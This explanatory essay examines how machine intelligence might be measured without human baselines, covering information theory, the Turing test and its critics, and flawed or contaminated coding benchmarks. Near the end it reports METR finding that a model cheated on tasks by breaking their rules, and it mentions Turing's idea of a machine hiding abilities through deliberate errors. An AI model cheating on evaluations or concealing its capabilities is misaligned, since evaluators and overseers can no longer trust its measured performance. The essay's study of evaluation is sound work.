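# Measuring emerging intelligence in artificial systems without relying on similarity to human behaviour

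## What is being measured, and where do humans enter the measurement?

Measuring machine intelligence means giving an artificial system a score or rank that reflects how intelligent it is. Psychologists have used tests to measure human intelligence for over a century. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred exam questions and an answer key. Nearly all of these tests depend on people in some way. People write the questions, supply the scores that a machine has to beat, and, in the Turing test, judge whether the machine could pass for a human.

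This dependence has become awkward as machines outperform the people who test them. In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) argues that any test whose difficulty is based on the performance of humans or current AI either becomes circular or soon saturates, meaning that the best systems all score near the top. Tests based on humans may also miss some forms of machine intelligence. In the Quanta Magazine podcast episode *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes AI as a form of "alien intelligence" and argues that adequate methods for measuring it do not yet exist.

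Some researchers have therefore looked for human-independent measures, which are defined without reference to human behaviour, human-written answers or human baselines (people's scores or times on the same tasks). Several candidates are intrinsic measures, which researchers compute from a system's internal structure or activity without using its test answers.

### Three properties that come apart

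Calling a machine "intelligent" can mean that it behaves like a person, that it does some task well, or that it is generally capable, meaning it can succeed at many kinds of task, including ones it was not prepared for. These qualities mostly occur together in people, so there is little need to distinguish them in everyday speech.

An animal can be skilled at a hard task without resembling a human. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, 2025) cites an experiment in which pigeons learned, in 15 to 30 days, to classify slides of breast tissue as cancerous or not with up to 95% accuracy. A panel of four birds did about as well as specialist pathologists. Conversely, a machine that perfectly imitated an average adult would pass for human but fail to read the slides, because the average adult can't read them either.

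A system can also be skilled at a task without being generally capable, even when the task is an intelligence test. Sanghi and Dowe (2003) presented such a system in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, report that the program consisted of about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words, and that it beat the human average of 100 on some tests. A person who scores above 100 can usually do many other things, but this program could only answer IQ questions.

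General capability is ambiguous, and a measure may track one sense of it and miss another. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluation, separates high performance across diverse tasks from the ability to accumulate and recombine skills. Ng draws a similar line between what a system can do at one moment and how well it adapts to new demands. Ng describes a language model with frozen internal settings as competent over the range it already covers but incapable of learning. The example is imperfect, since such a model can still pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt.

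### Four ways in for people

Some tests use people as the model to imitate. In the best known, Alan Turing's, a machine passes when judges cannot tell it from a person. Ng treats this as a special case of a more general test, in which a tester shows a system examples of a concept and asks for new ones. The system is intelligent about that concept if no chosen "distinguisher" can separate the new examples from the old beyond some tolerance. This becomes Turing's test when the concept is human conversation and the distinguishers are human judges. Other choices can give tests with no people in them, though somebody still has to make those choices.

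Far more often, people enter the measurement by writing the tasks and answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Of these, 43.3% used new questions written by hand, and 38.2% drew on human exams or other existing sources. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Tasks reflect their writers' choices. For example, the AIME, an American mathematics contest, bans calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark that borrows those questions is a poor guide to how well a model will handle larger numbers.

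The unit of the scale can also be based on human performance. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal on artificial general intelligence (AGI), lists ten mental faculties. It places a system on each by the percentage of people it outperforms in a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a score from 0% to 100%, where 100% means matching a well-educated adult. The evaluation group METR uses the time a skilled person would need for the longest tasks that a model completes with about 50% success.

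IQ scores and percentiles are hard to interpret for machines because both are defined relative to a human population. Test makers set that population's average IQ at 100 and the standard deviation at 15. Besold, Hernández-Orallo and Schmid (2015), in *Can machine intelligence be measured in the same way as human intelligence?*, point out that there is no population of machines to average over, and that nobody knows what a machine IQ of 524 would mean. On a percentile scale, two systems that both outperform everyone in the human sample get the same score, however far apart they are.

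Last, people judge a measure's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the property it is said to measure. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with any evidence of construct validity. This human influence is the hardest to remove. Even if a formula contains no human data, its inventor will still want to see it rank a strong system above a weak one, and will rely on human opinion about which is stronger.

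### Bits, programs and checkpoints

The proposed replacements draw heavily on information theory, which measures information in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Entropy is the average uncertainty about an outcome before it happens. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the formula is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits. Entropy is also a limit on compression, so a long record of the biased coin's tosses can be compressed to about 0.47 bits per toss on average at best. A forecaster who wrongly thinks this coin is fair has an average prediction loss of 1 bit per toss. Prediction loss is measured on unseen data, and it equals the number of bits per toss to which the forecasts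 could compress that data.

Mutual information is the amount that one thing reveals about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin and reports the result over a bad phone line that reverses one report in ten. The toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does the report. The pair together has 1.47 bits: 1 for the coin and 0.47 for whether the line reversed the report. The report therefore carries 1 + 1 − 1.47 = 0.53 bits about the toss. It would carry 1 bit over a perfect line and nothing over a line that reversed half the reports.

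Both quantities need probabilities, whereas Kolmogorov complexity applies to a single object. It is the length of the shortest program that produces the object. For example, the instruction `print("01"*500000)` generates a million digits of repeating 01, and is only 18 characters, or 144 bits, long. Almost no sequence of a million coin tosses has such a short program, because there are far fewer short programs than possible sequences. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of that length can be shortened by more than ten bits.

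Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly. Finding a shorter program lowers the estimate, but no general procedure can prove that a still shorter one does not exist. The length also depends on the reference machine, which is the programming language in which the program is written. Switching languages changes the length by at most a fixed amount, but Hernández-Orallo notes that this amount can be as large as a program that translates one language into the other. A difference of 10,000 bits is negligible for a million random digits, but it can dominate the measured complexity of a short letter series from an intelligence test.

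The remaining tool concerns how a neural network is trained. A network is a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, and training repeatedly corrects them. For example, a network with a single weight w might predict y as w times x and be trained on one example, x = 2 and y = 6. If w starts at 1, the prediction is 2 and the squared error is 16. Calculus gives the slope of the error with respect to w, here −16, so raising w reduces the error. A step against the slope, of 0.05 times its size, moves w to 1.8 and cuts the error to 5.76. A second step, using the new slope, moves w to 2.28 and cuts the error to about 2.07. Large language models are trained the same way, with billions of weights and with their prediction loss on text as the error.

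A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at some point in training. Here the checkpoints are 1, 1.8 and 2.28. Researchers can reload and measure each one to look for emergence over training, which means a property that later checkpoints have and earlier ones lack.

### What ten points are worth

The numbers from any measure may support less arithmetic than they seem to. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) applies the standard classification of scales to AI. A leaderboard ranking is ordinal, so it shows that model A is better than model B but not by how much. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal gaps mean equal amounts. A ratio scale, such as training time or energy use, also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense.

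Percentages look like a ratio scale, and for counting correct answers they are one. For ability they are not. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) links the two with an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, α the steepness of the curve, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. With α set to 1, going from 50% to 60% takes 0.41 units of capability, while going from 89% to 99% takes 2.50, about six times as much.

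The figure of six depends on the choice of curve. Replacing the logistic curve with the very similar one from the normal distribution lowers the ratio to about 4.3, and benchmark data will often fit either. This is why Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, concludes that AI capability has no good y-axis, because existing measures can rank models but their intervals do not reliably correspond to amounts of ability. A ranking is enough to tell whether one model is ahead of another, but judging whether progress is speeding up requires meaningful intervals. Perrier notes that even the ranking can fail when one system does better on some tasks and worse on others.

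A bit count measures the length of a code on a ratio scale, but it takes a further argument to show that half the bits means twice the intelligence, or twice anything else that people care about.

### The five checks

Given all this, a proposed measure has to answer five questions:

1. Does it predict success on tasks that its designers did not use to build it?
2. Does its ranking survive changes in arbitrary choices?
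3. Can it compare systems of different build?
4. Can someone raise it without raising capability?
5. Where does human judgment come back in?

Prediction comes first because predictions can show that a measure is wrong. Average scores predict poorly. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) observe in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that DeepSeek-R1's 79.8% average on AIME gives little idea of which questions the model will get right, and is a poor guide to its performance on other mathematics benchmarks. They rated 16,108 questions on 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning and specialist knowledge. Those ratings predicted success on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks better than rival methods that worked directly from the text of the questions. But people designed the demand scales, so they are not independent of humans.

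Researchers' arbitrary choices can affect how many abilities a set of benchmarks appears to measure. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used 96 model configurations and twelve benchmarks to examine whether benchmarks that imitate paid work measure anything separate from general test-taking. Using a statistical rule fixed in advance, Zhu found a single underlying ability. Yet summarising each model in three numbers predicted its scores on held-out work benchmarks better than summarising it in one when Zhu used linear methods, and worse when Zhu used methods based on decision trees. Earlier studies that Zhu cites used other models and other rules, and one found three abilities while another found eight.

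Mathematical definitions have the same problem. In Hernández-Orallo's test, models continue sequences, and a small language model serves as the reference machine that sets each question's difficulty in bits. With Qwen3-14B as the reference, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite falls to one-third accuracy at 94 bits and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 105. With Phi-4 as the reference, Gemini falls to that level at 125 bits and Claude at 97, which reverses their order. The two scales are based on only 51 and 38 questions, so chance may account for some of this difference.

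Intrinsic measures are most vulnerable when they are used to compare systems that are built differently. A quantity computed from a network's weights can't be calculated for Sanghi and Dowe's program, which has no weights, and would need a good deal of translation before it could be applied to a pigeon. Behavioural tests have a milder version of the problem. Besold and colleagues note that researchers test animals with rewards because instructions don't work on them, and changing how a test is given can change what it measures.

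The IQ program shows how easily a test score can be inflated. Practice helps people only modestly on intelligence tests, but a programmer can write software that does nothing except take the test. Measures of structure can be inflated too. Adding a billion weights to a network and setting them all to zero raises its parameter count without changing its behaviour.

Human judgment tends to enter a test in ways its designer did not watch for. Hernández-Orallo computes difficulty from a formula, without asking how many people solved a question. But the language model used in the calculation learned from human text, and the questions are in English and lean towards Western culture, a limitation that Hernández-Orallo acknowledges. The evidence that the test works also includes a correlation of 0.76 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarises how models score on ordinary benchmarks.

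## Why is passing for human weak evidence of intelligence?

Alan Turing described the first imitation test in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. The result of such a test depends only on the judges' verdict, so nobody has to mark the machine's answers right or wrong. Machines now pass versions of Turing's test, and researchers disagree about how much that reveals.

### What Turing proposed

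Turing started from a party game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out who is who. The man pretends to be the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing put a machine in the man's place and offered the new game as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too unclear to be worth discussing.

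He reasoned from how people treat each other. Nobody can observe another person's thinking directly, so people politely assume that everyone thinks. The psychologist Cameron Jones explains the consequence in an Arabic-language news report, Elaph's *"معركة خاسرة" للبشرية.. كيف أصبح التمييز بين الإنسان والروبوت شبه مستحيل؟* (2026): if people cannot reliably tell humans from machines, they have no grounds for saying that humans can think and machines cannot.

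Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would mistake the machine for the human at least 30% of the time after five minutes of questions. Contest organisers later treated this prediction as a pass mark, though Turing had not set one. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy writing in English, passed this threshold by convincing 33% of the judges. The philosopher Markus Pantsar, whom Elaph quotes, considers this unfair because the program's failings were roughly those that a judge would expect of such a boy.

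Turing recognised that a machine might think in a way "very different from what a man does", and he called this a very strong objection to his test. He answered that nobody need worry about it if a machine could still play the imitation game well. Passing was supposed to count in a machine's favour, but failing would not prove that it couldn't think.

Turing also expected a successful machine to hide some of its abilities. It would have to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because fast, faultless answers would reveal that it was a machine.

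### A change of instructions doubled the score

In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), each judge had a five-minute conversation with either a person or a program. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real people and 22% for ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

The pair's next experiment, from 2025, came closer to Turing's game. Dolan (2026) describes the design in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*. Each judge used a split screen to chat with a person and a program at the same time, and after five minutes had to say which was the human. The participants were 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited online, some acting as judges and others as the human partners. Judges who could not tell the two apart would pick the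 program as the human half the time.

Judges picked GPT-4.5 over a real person as the human 73% of the time. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance. Both models had been told to play an introverted young person familiar with internet culture and slang. When they were told only that they were in a Turing test, GPT-4.5's rate fell to 36% and LLaMa's to 38%. ELIZA scored 23%, and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 21%.

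GPT-4.5 had the same weights, and so the same knowledge and abilities, in both conditions, but a change of instructions doubled its score. One of the five checks is whether someone can raise a measure without raising capability, and the experimenters did so here. Whether GPT-4.5 passes also depends on the threshold. Without its persona it scored 36%, which is above the 30% in Turing's prediction but well below the 50% that would show judges to be guessing.

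The score does reflect some capability. Playing a part convincingly is a real ability, and ELIZA could not have done it whatever instructions it was given. But the score also depends on knowing which part to play, and in this experiment people supplied that knowledge. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen suggests that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out how to do so.

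More time did not help the judges much. With 205 new participants and fifteen-minute conversations, they picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. The two language models were again given the persona instructions.

Most of the judges made small talk about daily life, opinions and feelings. Their reasons for believing that a partner was human tended to be that it made small typing errors, didn't know about some topic, or answered directly without sounding formal. *A moral Turing test*, a study in which people guessed whether a human or a language model had written the justification for a choice, lists similar influences, including response length, typos and first-person pronouns. Bergen concludes that the Turing test increasingly measures humanlikeness. A model that answered every question correctly could well do worse on it than one that sometimes said it didn't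 know.

### The score depends on the judge

Machines can imitate more than conversation. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks. They then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. In most tests, the judge saw a single answer or a finished conversation and decided whether a human or a machine had produced it.

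Three of the tasks used language: captioning a photograph, answering a cue word with the first word that comes to mind, and holding a conversation. The other three used vision: naming the main colour of an image, naming three things in it, and looking around it, where the answer was the path of the gaze. Most of the AI judges were simple statistical classifiers trained on answers labelled as human or machine. The team's 2025 manuscript, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues), gives the share of answers that each kind of judge got right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

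| Task | Human judges: human answers | Human judges: machine answers | Trained classifiers: human answers | Trained classifiers: machine answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 67% | 46% | 72% | 83% |
| Word association | 58% | 47% | better overall than people | better overall than people |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 65% | 67% |
| Main colour | 55% | 61% | worse overall than people | worse overall than people |
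| Objects | 53% | 63% | 90% | 72% |
| Eye movements | 63% | 50% | 79% | 80% |

Averaged over human and machine answers, people were right between 53% and 58% of the time on every task, little better than chance. The classifiers detected differences that people missed, but they also had far more training, since the human judges in the main tests had none. Zhang and colleagues therefore retrained the classifiers on only as many examples as people saw in a separate experiment with feedback. In that comparison, people did better than the classifiers on captions and colour, and about equally well on conversation. The classifiers still did better on the other three tasks.

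Judges can also disagree about which machine is the better imitator. Of the chatbots in the conversation task, BlenderBot was the hardest for people to detect but the easiest for the classifier. People called BlenderBot human 67% of the time in conversations between two AI systems, but called the speakers human only 64% of the time in conversations between two people. Because the ranking changes with the judge, it fails the second check, on arbitrary choices.

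Using chatbots as judges does not solve the problem either. A Hungarian news report, Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* (2026), describes an experiment at Université Paris Cité in which seven language models from about mid-2025 questioned hidden partners. They correctly recognised 123 of 140 humans, but identified only 3 of 49 machines that had minimal instructions to act human and none of those with detailed instructions. Because they answered "human" in 218 of 238 tests, their success with real humans is little evidence that they could tell humans from machines.

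Sometimes a machine passes because the judges don't know what to look for. Zhang and colleagues showed people eye movements laid over the wrong picture, and their accuracy was 50%. Few people know what natural eye movements look like, so their failure to find fault with a machine's is weak evidence that the machine is intelligent.

The judge's freedom to ask questions matters too. In a live version, judges questioned a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo on topics of their own choosing, and identified the machine every time. The model sometimes revealed that it was an AI by giving that as its reason for refusing a question. Judges made some mistakes against LLaMA-3-70B with its safeguards switched off. Most of the systems in the study are now old (the newest include GPT-4o and Claude 3.7), so current models might do better.

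Zhang and colleagues also report that the ability to imitate people had minimal correlation with conventional measures of performance. This would be important if it held generally, but they compared the two directly only for image captions, where the conventional scores reward similarity to captions that people wrote. The model GIT had a higher caption score than the model BLIP, but BLIP imitated people better. It doesn't take much data to show that a machine can imitate people well by repeating their mistakes. If a dog in a photograph is so well hidden that people take it for a wolf, a machine that answers "wolf" is a good imitator but is wrong. The team states that it did not set out to measure intelligence.

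### Imitation without intelligence

A test result is strong evidence of intelligence if intelligent systems usually pass and unintelligent ones usually fail. Philosophers have attacked both conditions.

Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it. He imagined a machine that stores conversations. For an hour-long test, programmers write down every conversation that could fit into an hour and in which one party's replies make sense. When the judge types a first message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types out the reply recorded there. When the judge types a second message, the machine looks for a conversation that begins with all three messages so far, and so on until time is up. The machine would talk as sensibly as its programmers, but it would only be looking up replies.

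Nobody could build this machine. English carries roughly one bit of information per character once a reader knows what came before, so a judge who types 500 characters could type something like 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁵⁰, different sensible things. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, too few to store the table for even the first few minutes of conversation.

Block was arguing against the view that being intelligent simply means behaving in certain ways. A conceivable counterexample is enough to refute that view, so his machine did not need to be buildable. The counterexample is a weaker objection to using the test as evidence about real machines. A program that fits into a real computer cannot have stored a reply to everything, so it must have some way of producing suitable replies to messages it has never encountered. That requires some kind of generalisation, which a long, searching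 conversation tests.

Passing for human may take little intelligence, because short conversations with polite strangers leave a lot of room for tricks. ELIZA works largely by matching key words and turning the user's statements into questions, yet judges picked it as the human over a real person in 23% of contests.

John Searle's Chinese room argument of 1980 is often discussed alongside Block's, but it concerns understanding. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese and answers Chinese notes by following a rulebook. People outside the room would think he understood Chinese. Someone measuring what a system can do may leave open whether it understands anything, but Block's machine raises doubts about the capability itself, because it could do only what its programmers had already written down.

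### Intelligence without imitation

Robert French attacked the other condition in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990). He imagined an island where the only flying creatures are seagulls. Its philosophers decide that a machine can fly if observers watching by radar cannot tell it from a seagull. Planes, helicopters and bats would all fail. French thought that Turing's test was a test for thinking like a human, just as the islanders' test is one for flying like a seagull.

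French believed that no machine could pass the Turing test without having lived a human life. An interrogator could ask how well "Flugblogs" would do as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as the name of a child's teddy bear. People's reactions to such questions come from a lifetime of hearing words, eating breakfast and owning teddy bears, rather than from facts they learned. An interrogator who had first collected ordinary people's reactions could use them to identify the machine, however intelligent it was.

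French's prediction has held up poorly. The word-association task in Zhang and colleagues' study is similar to his questions, and human judges spotted the machine's associations only 47% of the time. Models trained on enough human writing can reproduce many human associations without having lived a human life. But trained classifiers did much better than people on the same task, so the machine's associations still differed statistically from those of humans, and French's well-prepared interrogator is closer to a trained classifier than to a casual judge. His main point doesn't depend on the prediction, because a system that had never learned human reactions to cereal names would not be worse at mathematics as a result.

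Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. They separate this from likeness to people, which can be outward familiarity (acting as we do) or inward familiarity (working by the same mechanisms). The Turing test measures outward familiarity in conversation. They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", with superhuman skill in some areas and mistakes that hardly any human would make, sometimes in the same area.

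Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is image recognition. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet a program that had labelled it correctly now gets it badly wrong. Some critics took this as proof that such programs never understand what they are labelling. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer the explanation of Ilyas and colleagues, whose 2019 experiments indicated that the programs respond consistently to real patterns in the image that people cannot see. Humans are also fooled by optical illusions, which might look ridiculous to a creature immune to them, but nobody cites this as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

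Chilson and Schwitzgebel claim that a bizarre error on one task, or a few, does not by itself show that a system lacks general intelligence. Failure across a wide range of tasks would still count against it, so a defender could not excuse every failure as strangeness. They apply the same rule to successes, so a high IQ score does not by itself show that a system has general intelligence.

Their claim that intelligence can't sensibly be reduced to a single number is less certain. They argue that the possible goals and environments are countless, with no natural way to weight them, and that skills often correlate poorly between species. But among the language models in Zhu's study, benchmark scores pointed to one underlying ability. Those models are built and trained in similar ways, so a single scale might work tolerably well for comparing similar systems but not for comparing a language model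 with an octopus.

Likeness to people could also become a worse guide to intelligence over time. *Beyond the Imitation Game*, a summary of a paper in the journal Discover Artificial Intelligence, calls the use of humans as the yardstick a presumption without strong theoretical or empirical support. It argues that general intelligence requires a system to explore and to change how it learns, and that such a system may form its own goals and drift away from human ways of thinking. Systems would then become less like people as they became more intelligent. This is a forecast, and the summary offers no measurements of such a drift. If the drift did occur, an imitation test would be poor at detecting it, because the test would record the divergence as failure.

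Pantsar's alternative to Turing's test also uses human judges, but in a different role. According to Elaph, he would place an AI system in an existing community, such as an online group of mathematicians, without telling the members, and question them after some time. The mathematicians would see the system's contributions to their subject as well as its small talk. The proposal still involves concealment, though Pantsar criticises Turing's test for putting too much weight on deceiving the judge.

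### Breadth in place of likeness

The best defence of inferring intelligence from behaviour doesn't require that behaviour to resemble a human's. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made this case in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a Nature essay published in February 2026. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen of the GPT-4.5 experiment.) They read Turing as asking whether machines could show the flexible, general competence typical of human thought, and think the answer now looks like yes.

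Chen and colleagues begin their case with the GPT-4.5 result but do not rely on it alone. They infer general intelligence from how many fields current models cover and how far they get in each. People judge one another's intelligence the same way, by what others can do, without inspecting their brains. Chen and colleagues hold that a system can be generally intelligent without thinking or behaving like a human, and without knowing everything.

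The argument avoids several of the difficulties above. Breadth makes a lookup table even less plausible, and a model earns no credit for making typing errors or hiding its skill at arithmetic. The argument also avoids the problem French illustrates with his islanders, because a helicopter that carries people where they want to go has shown that it can fly. But it doesn't supply a measure. Somebody has to decide which fields count and how much depth is enough, and the essay's title indicates that the standard is human level. Much of the evidence of breadth also comes from exam-style benchmarks, which have their own problems.

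In "The next Turing tests", a Science article of August 2026, Hernández-Orallo and six co-authors object to using the human level as the standard for AI. According to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from the Cambridge institute of one of the co-authors, the Turing test has long been out of use as a formal benchmark, but its focus on human-like intelligence still shapes talk of AGI and superintelligence. Europa Press reports the same argument, that continuing to ask whether AI has reached or overtaken humans repeats Turing's logic. The objection also applies to Chen and colleagues, who don't require AI to resemble humans but still use humans as the standard.

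The Science article proposes evaluating AI from three standpoints instead. From the standpoint of diversity, evaluators ask whether a system's profile of capabilities, tendencies, strengths and weaknesses suits a particular role, so they don't have to rank every system on a single scale. The pigeons that sort slides of breast tissue would be judged suited to that one job without being ranked above or below a pathologist.

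The second standpoint is partnership. Evaluators look at whether working with the system over the long term supports people's thinking and creativity or makes them dependent on it and less skilled. The third, systemicity, considers effects on society, including people who never use the system. Europa Press reports that the researchers also want simulated trials before release to anticipate benefits and harms.

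These are good reasons to evaluate AI in more than one way, but partnership and systemicity make people more central to the evaluation, because evaluators would measure effects on people. A system could become much more capable while its effect on its users got worse. Diversity comes closer to a human-independent measure, because a profile of abilities need not use human scores as its unit. But people would still choose which abilities to list and which roles to fill, and a profile drawn up for a known role is little help in evaluating an unfamiliar system that nobody has yet found a use for.

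## Why are benchmark scores disputed as a measure of general capability?

A benchmark marks a system's answers against a key instead of relying on human judges, as an imitation test does. A machine gains nothing by imitating human habits such as typing errors, and anyone with the questions and the key can repeat the marking. Critics still dispute how much the scores reveal about general capability. A score can rise without the system becoming more capable, and even an uninflated score only describes how one system did on one set of questions.

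### How a score rises without capability

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether AI can repair software. Each problem is a fault that was reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and writes its own repair. Automatic tests hidden from the model then check whether the repair works. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers check 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies widely quoted their scores on it as evidence of progress.

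In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the problem description, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. In another 18.8% of the problems, the tests checked for work that the description had not specified.

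Faults like these lower the scores of models that have not seen the answers and give an advantage to models that have. Developers train language models on text from the internet, which includes the code and release notes of the projects that SWE-bench draws on. A model trained on that text may learn that the missing function was called `get_annotation`. It can then use that name in the benchmark and pass a test that a better programmer who did not know it would fail. Researchers call this contamination, and it can happen without anyone intending to cheat.

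OpenAI first noticed the leaks when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model recalled which version of the software had introduced a parameter the tests required. OpenAI then used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three reproduced details of some original problems or fixes, including, in Claude's case, a programmer's comment word for word.

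Of the 500 problems, 82 are faulty, so a model that solved only the other 418 would score about 84%. The best score had risen by 6 points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, and GPT-5.2's 31 suspicious solutions account for 6.2 points. Memory alone could therefore produce a gain of that size, though this doesn't prove that leaks produced this one, since earlier models may have solved some of the same problems.

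OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark, but withdrew the recommendation less than five months later, on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The best models' scores on its 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit behind the withdrawal. An automatic filter flagged 286 problems for closer review. AI agents under human supervision found 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken overall. The news site The Decoder reports one case in which the instructions specified a single space but the hidden test required two.

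If 30% of the problems are broken, a model that solves every sound one scores 70%. A model that scores 80.3% must also have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lax tests could account for much of this, because the engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's problems was tests that let incomplete repairs pass. To pass the other broken problems, the model had to guess an unstated requirement or remember the original fix, though OpenAI found far fewer signs of leaks in this benchmark than in SWE-bench Verified.

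Ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks also contain mistakes. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) re-examined several older ones and found that, on most of them, more than half of the models' recorded errors came from wrong answers in the key or from bad questions. A model that already scores near the top of such a benchmark may be able to gain points only by giving wrong answers that the key marks as correct.

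A developer can also train for a test without seeing its answers. If a company trained its model on thousands of practice repairs in the style of SWE-bench's 12 projects, the model would get better at that sort of repair and its score would probably rise. The score wouldn't show whether the model had also improved at designing a new program or working in another programming language.

A company can raise its benchmark score without improving its model by testing several versions and publishing only the best score. Suppose it has ten equally good versions, each with an independent 80% chance of solving any one of 500 problems. Their scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, and the best of the ten will average nearly 83%, an apparent gain of almost three points. The effect is smaller on real benchmarks, where all the versions tend to solve the same easy problems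 and fail the same hard ones.

### Counting in hours of human work

The evaluation group METR reports a length of time instead of a percentage. It gives models software tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day or more. Models usually succeed more often on short tasks than on long ones, so METR can fit a curve that relates a model's success rate to the time people need. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 50%. For example, a model that completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks has a time horizon of four hours. This is the time a person would need, and the model itself may finish a four-hour task in only ten minutes.

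This unit is easy to understand, and the scale has no maximum score. But the time a person needs isn't always a good guide to how hard a task is for a machine. Multiplying two 100-digit numbers on paper would take a person hours, while a computer does it in a fraction of a second. The unit also can't describe a task that no person can complete.

Long time horizons are also difficult to measure. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so estimates beyond that length are based on very little data. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating, or breaking a task's rules, than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. Its estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it counted the runs that involved cheating.

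| Runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Each rule has a drawback. Counting the runs as failures assumes the model couldn't do any of the tasks honestly, though it may have been able to do some. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

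METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The model's time horizon badly fails the check on arbitrary choices, because a single decision about how to score cheating changes the result by a factor of more than 20. That decision would matter much less for a model that rarely cheated.

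### Right once or right every time

A success rate of 50% is little use to someone who needs the work done properly every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's ceiling, which is what it can do at least once in several tries, from its floor, which is what it does every time. The paper's benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with one question and three close variants.

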